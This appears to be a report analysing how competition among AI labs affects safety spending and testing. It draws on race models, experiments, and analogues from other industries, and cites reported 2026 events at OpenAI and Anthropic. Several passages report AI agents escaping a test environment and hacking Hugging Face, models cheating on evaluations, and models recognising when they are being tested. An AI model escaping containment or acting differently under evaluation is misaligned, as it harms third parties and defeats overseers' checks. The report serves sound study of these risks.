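Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. If a company can convince its rivals that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too, and all may gain. In Gan's model, rivals' reaction to a small slowdown by one lab depends on the size of the prize compared with the business a losing lab keeps. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this threshold, so a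 small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times.

If every lab published all its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because a lab's extra research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, and the lab would receive only a third of the benefit of speed along with its third of the harm. But companies that release their work usually wait first and keep some of it private, which gives them back part of their head start. Published research also reaches foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

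### More competitors

In Gan's main scenario, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 percent risk. Three labs put in 50 percent, and four put in everything not used for safety research, which raises the risk to 81 percent. Each additional lab brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed total. In both models, more competitors make the outcome worse.

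A year before co-writing the AGI paper, Polborn (2025) found the opposite in *Competitively Irresponsible*. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes them less reckless. They all choose the same level of risk, which depends only on the most reckless player. A regulator who believed this model would worry about who the competitors were rather than how many there were.

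Gan's formula suggests that extra competitors could weaken the incentive to race. When many labs compete, each has a small chance of winning, so the ordinary business it would keep if it lost makes up more of what it has to protect. In the version of his model where every lab adds its own hazard, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens after that. The total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five he tried, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

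Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems are technically similar. But a firm may also wait, so that its rivals take the risks and it can learn from the results. Waiting makes sense when a follower can catch up cheaply, but much less sense when the first firm to enter keeps the market.

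So the theory does not settle whether merging AI companies would make them safer. In all of these models, going from two firms to one ends the race, but whether adding a fifth firm reduces safety depends on what that firm brings and how the firms share the prize.

### Slowing down without a common rule

The labs in these models choose one speed and keep to it, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible).

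As the two firms advance, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. The threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below it. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits. This risk may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability increases. If both advance together, their profits grow at α − β.

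Say that both firms start level with the threshold. If they pace, rising exactly as fast as it does, each firm is worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

times its current yearly profit, where *r* is the discount rate. If they race, their profits grow faster but may end at any time, and each firm is worth

1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ],

where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing one does. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

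λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.06, the cutoff is 3 percent a year. With a discount rate of 8 percent and a hazard of 4 percent, each firm is worth 20 times its yearly profit if both pace and 16.7 times if both race.

Above that cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium. Each firm keeps to the safe speed because it expects the other to respond if it pulls ahead. Racing can also be an equilibrium, so the firms may not end up pacing. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up the full α by slowing down, because its rival will not slow down in return, so it is better off racing if λ is no more than (1 − *g*)α. Setting α at 0.10 and β at 0.04 gives three regions.

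| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 3 percent a year | Race |
| From 3 to 5 percent | Pace if each expects the other to, otherwise race |
| Above 5 percent | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

The middle region is a stag hunt. Below it, both firms are better off racing, if only their own profits are counted, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster within a decade, and firms that counted only their own profits would accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to everyone else.

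Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the cutoffs would fall to 1.2 and 2 percent, so a hazard of 3 percent would rule out constant racing. Patience also helps when the hazard grows during a race, because patient owners give more weight to the dangerous years at the end. Short-termism and rivalry can therefore reinforce each other.

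The outcome also depends on where the firms start. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it has to wait while the other catches up, which its executives may find hard to justify to investors. If both are already far above the threshold, they keep racing because they would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety to catch up. The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, even if they spend more on safety research.

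### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the precipice* finds that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes it harder to pace development. Governments deciding whether AI companies should disclose their progress therefore seem to be getting opposite advice.

In the older model, if two teams compete with enmity and the range of capability both at 1, and neither knows who is ahead, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know that one team leads by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level no higher than 0.2, because above that its rival could win by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. Two teams with random capabilities differ by a third on average, so across many races the chance of disaster is about 67 percent when both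 know the gap, compared with 50 percent when neither does.

The average combines two opposing effects. A leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extends the older model and separates the effects. Firms compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close.

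Teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, so each can respond if its rival speeds up. The threat of that response keeps both firms at a measured pace, but only if they can see each other's speed.

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only when a model is deployed, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the lag and keeps it even after the rival starts to race. With the rates used above and a constant hazard of 4 percent, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to nearly 13 years. At 3.1 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag is only about one year. If the lag exceeds the limit for a given hazard, the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since both would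 prefer to pace but neither can trust the other to. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, secrecy does not matter, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival did not.

The dynamic model fits AI companies better because they release models every few months and can change their plans when a competitor does. But the older result still applies to decisions a company cannot reverse, such as skipping the last tests before a release because a rival is a week behind.

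Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. The evaluators could also limit the harm that the older model predicts by reporting only whether a company was keeping to a safe pace, not how far ahead it was. But below the lower cutoff they would make no difference, because both firms would prefer to race even if each could see everything the other did.

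## What studies find when competition increases

The race models show how competition could make developers less careful, but not whether it does. Comparing more and less competitive markets can't show this either. A large prize attracts many firms and may also attract reckless ones, so competition and carelessness could rise together even if neither caused the other. A convincing study needs competition to vary for reasons unrelated to how careful the competitors are, or a comparison group that does the same work with less competition. Researchers can't add AI companies to the market at random, so the best evidence comes from a laboratory game and from other industries.

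### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

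Unsafe choices put a winner's earnings at risk. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a third of that chance. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

These rules make an occasional Unsafe choice very attractive. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds turns a tie worth 50 points into a win worth 100. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90 percent, that choice adds only a 10 percent risk.

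Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and each player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Players in that group seem to have taken more risks, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

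A further search for patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice (a coefficient of about 0.61). That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

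Patterns that researchers find by searching their data are weaker evidence than ones they predicted, because someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns should expect about one to pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the response to rivals, since chance alone would produce such a strong result only about once in 500 tries. But Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that type of analysis, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3 and the result narrowly failed the 5 percent test.

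A bigger problem is that the experiment did not vary competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so we can't tell how often people would have chosen Unsafe with no rival, or with three. The players also had no customers, regulators or worried colleagues, and their Unsafe choices exposed nobody else to a disaster. They saw what their rival did in every round, whereas an AI company can rarely see how much testing a competitor has skipped. The experiment makes it plausible that companies copy each other's risks, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

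### Rushing to publish

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. The first team to publish gets more of the credit, so a team that takes longer risks losing some credit.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used about 20,000 of these structures to study how that risk affects quality. They could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they estimated it by predicting, from what scientists already knew about a protein, how often other papers would cite the work. Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other on the most promising proteins by this measure than on the least promising. The table shows the effects they found in four comparisons of more and less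 contested work.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising proteins with unpromising ones | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among scientists with less to gain from being first | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins with those of other species | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
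| Scientists told that a rival was likely with those told it was unlikely | 6 months shorter (11 instead of 17) | 3.4 percent lower score for planned checks |

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would take a structure from the middle of the ranking to about 34th from the bottom out of 100.

The first comparison could mislead if promising proteins are also harder to work with. When Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size, a rough guide to difficulty, the estimate shrank by only about 10 percent. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures. These groups' work was also lower in quality for more promising proteins, but the decline was less steep. Ordinary laboratories matched their quality on unpromising proteins and did worse only where there was more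 competition.

The human proteins provide a separate check because they are more likely to attract rival teams, probably because of their medical uses, but are no more complex than the others. In the survey, Hill and Stein randomly assigned the two scenarios to 309 structural biologists, so differences between proteins cannot explain the answers. But only about one in ten of the biologists they contacted responded, and the survey recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

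Structures that actually ended up in a race fit this pattern less well. They were barely worse than the rest, and the difference could easily be chance. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, who often never appear in the data. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the case for an effect on quality depends on indirect measures of competition.

Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Repairing rushed research is therefore more like retraining an AI model than distributing a software patch. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

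Scientists rushed even though the penalty for coming second was limited. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners.

### Garages that customers can leave

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages have to attract drivers in other ways, such as by letting their cars pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and they might take their repair business elsewhere too.

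In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional garage, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

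Bennett and colleagues tested whether dense neighbourhoods simply have better-maintained cars. They looked at garages that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars provides stronger evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several of the car's self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars could have only one, so cheating was harder with them. Each additional rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. Better maintenance would not produce such a sharp difference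 between model years.

Garages in their first year of testing responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. The new garages had few regular customers, and because the price was fixed, they couldn't offer discounts to attract more.

Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates without observing it directly. Garages also chose their own locations, which makes the study weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. If garages had been free to set their prices, they might have competed on price instead of leniency. The study is still good evidence for Anderson's suspicion that software vendors shop around for lenient security evaluators, because in both cases the customer benefits from a lenient inspector while other people bear much of the risk.

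### Rivals with the same flaw

But competition seems to speed up patching when several software vendors share a flaw, often because they use the same code. In the study of shared flaws mentioned earlier, Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it.

The effect of companies in other markets suggests that companies have reasons to patch quickly besides the risk of losing customers to rivals. Once one company releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw and then attack the customers of companies that have not patched yet. Direct rivals add commercial pressure, because customers can see that one vendor has fixed the problem while another hasn't.

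Flaws shared by more companies may also be more serious or get more publicity, and either could itself speed up patching. The study measures how quickly patches arrive, not how well they work, so a vendor that rushed out a faulty patch would look good. Because it covers repairs, it is also of little use for judging how many flaws vendors left in their products before release.

Web browsers are free and make their money from advertising, so their makers compete on quality instead of price. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examines how competition affects the release of browser security patches. An earlier version of this research, using patches from 2009 to 2018, found that browser makers released patches faster when fewer companies dominated the market, although the benefit shrank if one company became too dominant.

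Most people don't choose a browser by its patching record, so a browser maker may gain few users by patching faster than a rival. A company with many users has more advertising revenue to protect from a scandal. But browsers and how companies update them changed a great deal over that decade, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from competition.

### When competition helps

These findings make more sense if we ask how customers respond when a firm becomes safer. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to spend another month on safety work. Let *g* be the extra amount each customer would pay for the improvement they can see, and *l* the amount by which the delay or inconvenience makes the product less attractive. Let *k* be the number of customers who change firms for each dollar of difference, and *m* the profit on each customer. Finally, let *n* be everything else the firm gains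 or loses from the work, such as lower legal costs and higher wages. The month of work is then worth

*m* × *k* × (*g* − *l*) + *n*.

Competition increases *k* because customers have more firms to choose from. A higher *k* makes the safety work more profitable if *g* is greater than *l* and less profitable if *g* is less than *l*.

Suppose the firm earns $1,000 per customer and gains $50,000 from the work in other ways. Customers would pay $50 more for the improvement if they could see it, but the delay makes the product worth $20 less to them. The table shows what the work is worth to the firm.

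| | Customers see the improvement | Customers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet market (2 customers switch per dollar) | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Competitive market (10 customers switch per dollar) | $350,000 | −$150,000 |

The firm in the quiet market does the work whether or not customers can see it. When the market is competitive, the firm has a much stronger reason to make visible improvements, but it stops making the invisible ones. Competition generally raises the quality that buyers can observe and lowers the quality they can't.

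The rule holds only if buyers want the quality they can see, and want it more than whatever they give up to get it. Drivers could tell whether a garage had failed their car, but they preferred a garage that passed it, so *g* was negative for them. Anyone could look up the quality of a protein structure, yet quality fell because scientific credit depends so much on being first.

Patching is a favourable case because a vendor that patches faster is also safer, provided the patch works, so *l* is close to zero. In the laboratory race, playing Safe always slowed players down, and there were no customers to reward them for it.

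Competition usually reduces the profit on each customer as well. If *m* falls by a larger proportion than *k* rises, competition will weaken both effects instead of strengthening them. The firm may also have less money for safety work of any kind.

### What AI customers can see

No study has measured how competition affects each kind of AI safety. The table gives what the condition above would lead us to expect.

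| Safety property | What customers can see | Likely effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|
| Few mistakes in ordinary work | Many of the mistakes, as they use the model | Improves |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in a web page or document | Large customers can test for known attacks | Improves against attacks that customers test |
| Refusal to help with dangerous requests | Refusals, including needless ones | Mixed, but erodes where customers want fewer refusals |
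| Thorough testing for dangerous abilities | Mostly what the company chooses to publish | Erodes |
| Protection of the model's weights | Very little | Erodes unless the developer's own losses are large enough |
| No concealed objectives | Almost nothing | Erodes |

AI models' refusals are the closest parallel to emissions tests. A customer whose harmless chemistry question is refused may try another model, while the potential victims of a chemical attack have no say in which model people buy. But some customers do want strict limits. A bank, for example, would not want its customer-service assistant to explain how to make a poison, and it can check for this before buying.

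A developer benefits from protecting its weights because a thief could use them to compete with it. In the formula, this benefit is part of *n*, which does not depend on whether customers notice but leaves out the harm a theft would do to others.

Published test scores could reveal some of the hidden properties, but only if products that score well also behave well outside the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen installed devices that could guess when a car was being tested and change how it behaved. It also describes research linking fierce competition to more cheating by car makers, though the research relied on statistical models and is weaker evidence of cause than the study of New York garages.

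An AI developer could get a misleading score without intending to cheat, for instance by training a model on problems too similar to those in the test. If customers chose models by their scores, competition would push developers to raise scores whether or not the models became safer.

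## What AI companies did with testing time, computing power and staff

If competition weakens the safety work that customers cannot see, AI companies are likely to give that work less time, computing power and staff than they otherwise would. Companies seldom publish these figures, so most of what outsiders know comes from executives' statements, employees who talked to reporters or resigned, and a few researchers who counted published papers.

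### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models from several months to a few days. The newspaper's sources were eight people, either OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was expected to release the following week.

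They also complained that OpenAI had sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, or had cited an earlier model's abilities instead of testing the new one. TechBriefly attributed the hurried testing to OpenAI's desire to stay ahead of its competitors, especially as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gained ground with models that anyone can download.

According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, used automated tools and tested nearly final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI and Heidecke defended the shorter schedule and did not deny it. The figures were leaked, however, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

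Testers made similar complaints in July 2026. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not match these times to particular models, so we can't tell which of the main 2026 releases got the least testing. The two reports also may not show a single trend from months to weeks to days, because the testers may have been different people doing different work.

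### What a week of testing buys

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. A person who can check 200 answers a day needs 50 days to check a model's answers to 10,000 dangerous questions, while another AI model can grade them in an afternoon. A company that automated its grading could cut testing from months to days and learn nearly as much from those questions. But testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months of testing. They probably needed that time to work out what to ask, so running the old questions faster would not have helped them.

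Testers' access to the model matters as much as the time they have. Outside testers often share a single connection to it, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer allows 5,000 requests an hour, split equally among five groups. If one attempt at a hacking task takes 200 requests, each group can make five attempts an hour, or 840 a week. A group with the connection to itself could make 4,200.

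The fewer times testers try a model, the less they can conclude from seeing no misbehavior. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 840 attempts without misbehavior, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves less than about once in 280 attempts. After 4,200, the limit is about once in 1,400. A model that passed all 4,200 could still misbehave about 700 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

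This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which extra attempts do not ensure. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

Money can limit testing before time does. Many leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests are a poor measure of their limits. One AI company wanted a harder test built on unpublished software flaws, and approached Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp. Canal said he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

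Better measures of testing would include the number of attempts, the computing power used for each, and the hours experts spent looking for new problems. Developers could also report whether testers had the final version, whether they could switch off its safeguards, and how long the company had to act on their findings. Even a long test is unlikely to change much if it finishes the night before a launch. The most informative figure would be how often a bad result led a company to change or delay a release.

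Even these measures would miss some dangers if they began only when training ended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A longer wait before public release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable enough model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests.

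Outside testers are poorly placed to demand more time or access, because developers give them access voluntarily. Chan thinks deadlines are short and access is limited because testers have to stay on developers' "good side". Anderson had a similar worry about software vendors who choose and pay their own security evaluators.

### The 20 percent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on the problem over those four years.

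This promise was smaller than 20 percent of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have, and it could be read in at least two ways. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled the total every year, it would have 800 in the fourth. A team that got a fifth of the original machines throughout would have 20 units each year, and its share would fall from 20 percent of the total to 2.5 percent in the fourth year. A team that got 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, would have 5 units each year, and its share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

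Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

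OpenAI's promise is public, but the evidence that it broke the promise comes from insiders, most of them anonymous. Leike knew better than almost anyone what the team received. His public complaint supports the reports, but he gave no figure.

### What OpenAI moved in 2026

The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees warned executives, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. In August, OpenAI said its new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

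According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 30 September that the company now monitored all its training runs. He also said it had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring.

These percentages are hard to compare because each is a share of a different total. Anthropic's figure for its own safety research, mentioned earlier, is a share of yet another total.

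| Figure | Share of what | How outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 2023 | Computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Company promise, which insiders say it did not keep |
| About 20%, August 2026 | Extra computing on top of the work that OpenAI monitors | Company statement |
| 5 to 10%, September 2026 | OpenAI's computing resources, moved out of training | Executive's interview |
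| About 6%, 2026 | Anthropic's research computing in one sample week | Company statement |

Chen described an increase without giving the total, so his words would fit a rise from 1 to 8 percent or from 15 to 22 percent. Monitoring alone could also account for the whole increase. If it adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that work makes up between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add between 5 and 10 percent of the total. In that case, OpenAI would be watching its models much more closely but doing no more research into why they misbehave.

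After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, in August, the GPUs allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed GPUs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. So for every 100 GPUs that had been working on Astra-class models, about 59 were freed and 50 of those went to other models, leaving nine for everything else. Some of the work on other models may have been safety research, but a large cut in work on the most dangerous models doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in safety work.

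Rivalry can redirect computing power inside OpenAI. In September, the company set its latest internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that insiders saw the result as a victory in the commercial race. But the article does not suggest that the computing power came from a safety team.

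Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI wanted to set a norm for the industry, but would not give up so much that it fell far behind the frontier.

### Who is left to do the work

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff so often that headcounts are of little use. At the end of 2023, one team dealt with misuse of existing models and another, Superalignment, studied future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on long-term AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to about 16. In July 2026, Heidecke, the head of safety, left and OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

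At the end of that month, OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. Senior employees in other teams took over work on particular dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI called the change part of its streamlining before a stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

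When a company dissolves a safety team, other teams can continue its work. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may hear about problems sooner and find it easier to get them fixed. But Holmström and Milgrom's argument about bonuses suggests that a manager responsible for both speed and safety may take time from whichever is harder to measure. Cuts to safety work are easier to see when a separate team does it.

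Safety researchers also need computing power. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with Chen, describes a research lab of about 500 people whose leaders rank about 300 projects and decide which get computing power. Safety projects in that ranking have to compete with projects that might produce the next product. Hiring more safety researchers would achieve little if their projects kept ranking too low to get much computing power.

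#### Departures

Several people who resigned from AI companies in 2026 said that speed was taking priority over safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, saying that its safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint that OpenAI fixed safety problems only after they emerged. He thought the company moved too fast for anyone to change this from inside.

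OpenAI has also fired three researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Counting them among the resignations would mix people who lost confidence in the company with people it dismissed.

A list of departures is a poor measure of staffing for other reasons too. It leaves out people the companies hired in the same months, and it may include people who never did safety work. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew the most attention, had spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Some people who leave one company also join a rival, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

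Altman has given a more personal explanation for the exits from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told the New Yorker "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. If researchers leave because they dislike his outlook, their departures are weak evidence of how much the company spends on safety.

#### The complaint about underinvestment

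Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, made the most direct accusation about spending. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

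Benton gave no budget or staff numbers. He had some stake in the argument, since he was joining an organisation that provides the outside checks he called for, but colleagues still at Anthropic said much the same. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

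Hubinger's admission does not prove underinvestment, because there may be no known way to produce such a plan, however much a company spends. But he also put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. If he is right, safety research would be worth a great deal even with a small chance of success.

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Coxon's resignation. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that the two often aren't in tension, because more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan adds that such models fail less often but that their failures can be more severe.

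Business Standard reported that the day after Benton's post, Amodei called for slower progress so that companies could spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, security and testing. This comes close to conceding Benton's point, though Amodei described a shortage of time rather than a shortfall in Anthropic's budget. Extra money cannot always make up for lost time, especially if each safety experiment depends on the result of the last.

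#### Counting papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found fewer than 100 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader category, classing 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers (about 12 percent) as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies and six universities and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. They found that the companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

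A shift towards alignment and testing suggests that competition does not drive out all safety research. But in a count of papers, a long study of concealed objectives counts the same as a short paper on a new test. Companies may also keep useful safety research private, perhaps because it would help a competitor or an attacker, so a company could publish less safety research while doing more of it.

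### What a company can call safety

Much AI safety work also makes a product better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Leike helped develop, people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers wanted to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, but the technique also helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for.

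Companies can't easily separate safety work from other development work in their accounts, even if they want to. In describing its research process, OpenAI groups catching bugs with catching unsafe behaviour, as parts of the infrastructure for testing improvements during training. An engineer who builds that infrastructure might work on both safety and speed under the same plan.

An invented budget shows how much the label matters. Suppose a company divides part of its research computing like this:

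| Work | Share of research computing |
|---|---|
| Looking for concealed objectives | 3% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 4% |
| Monitoring agents during training | 8% |
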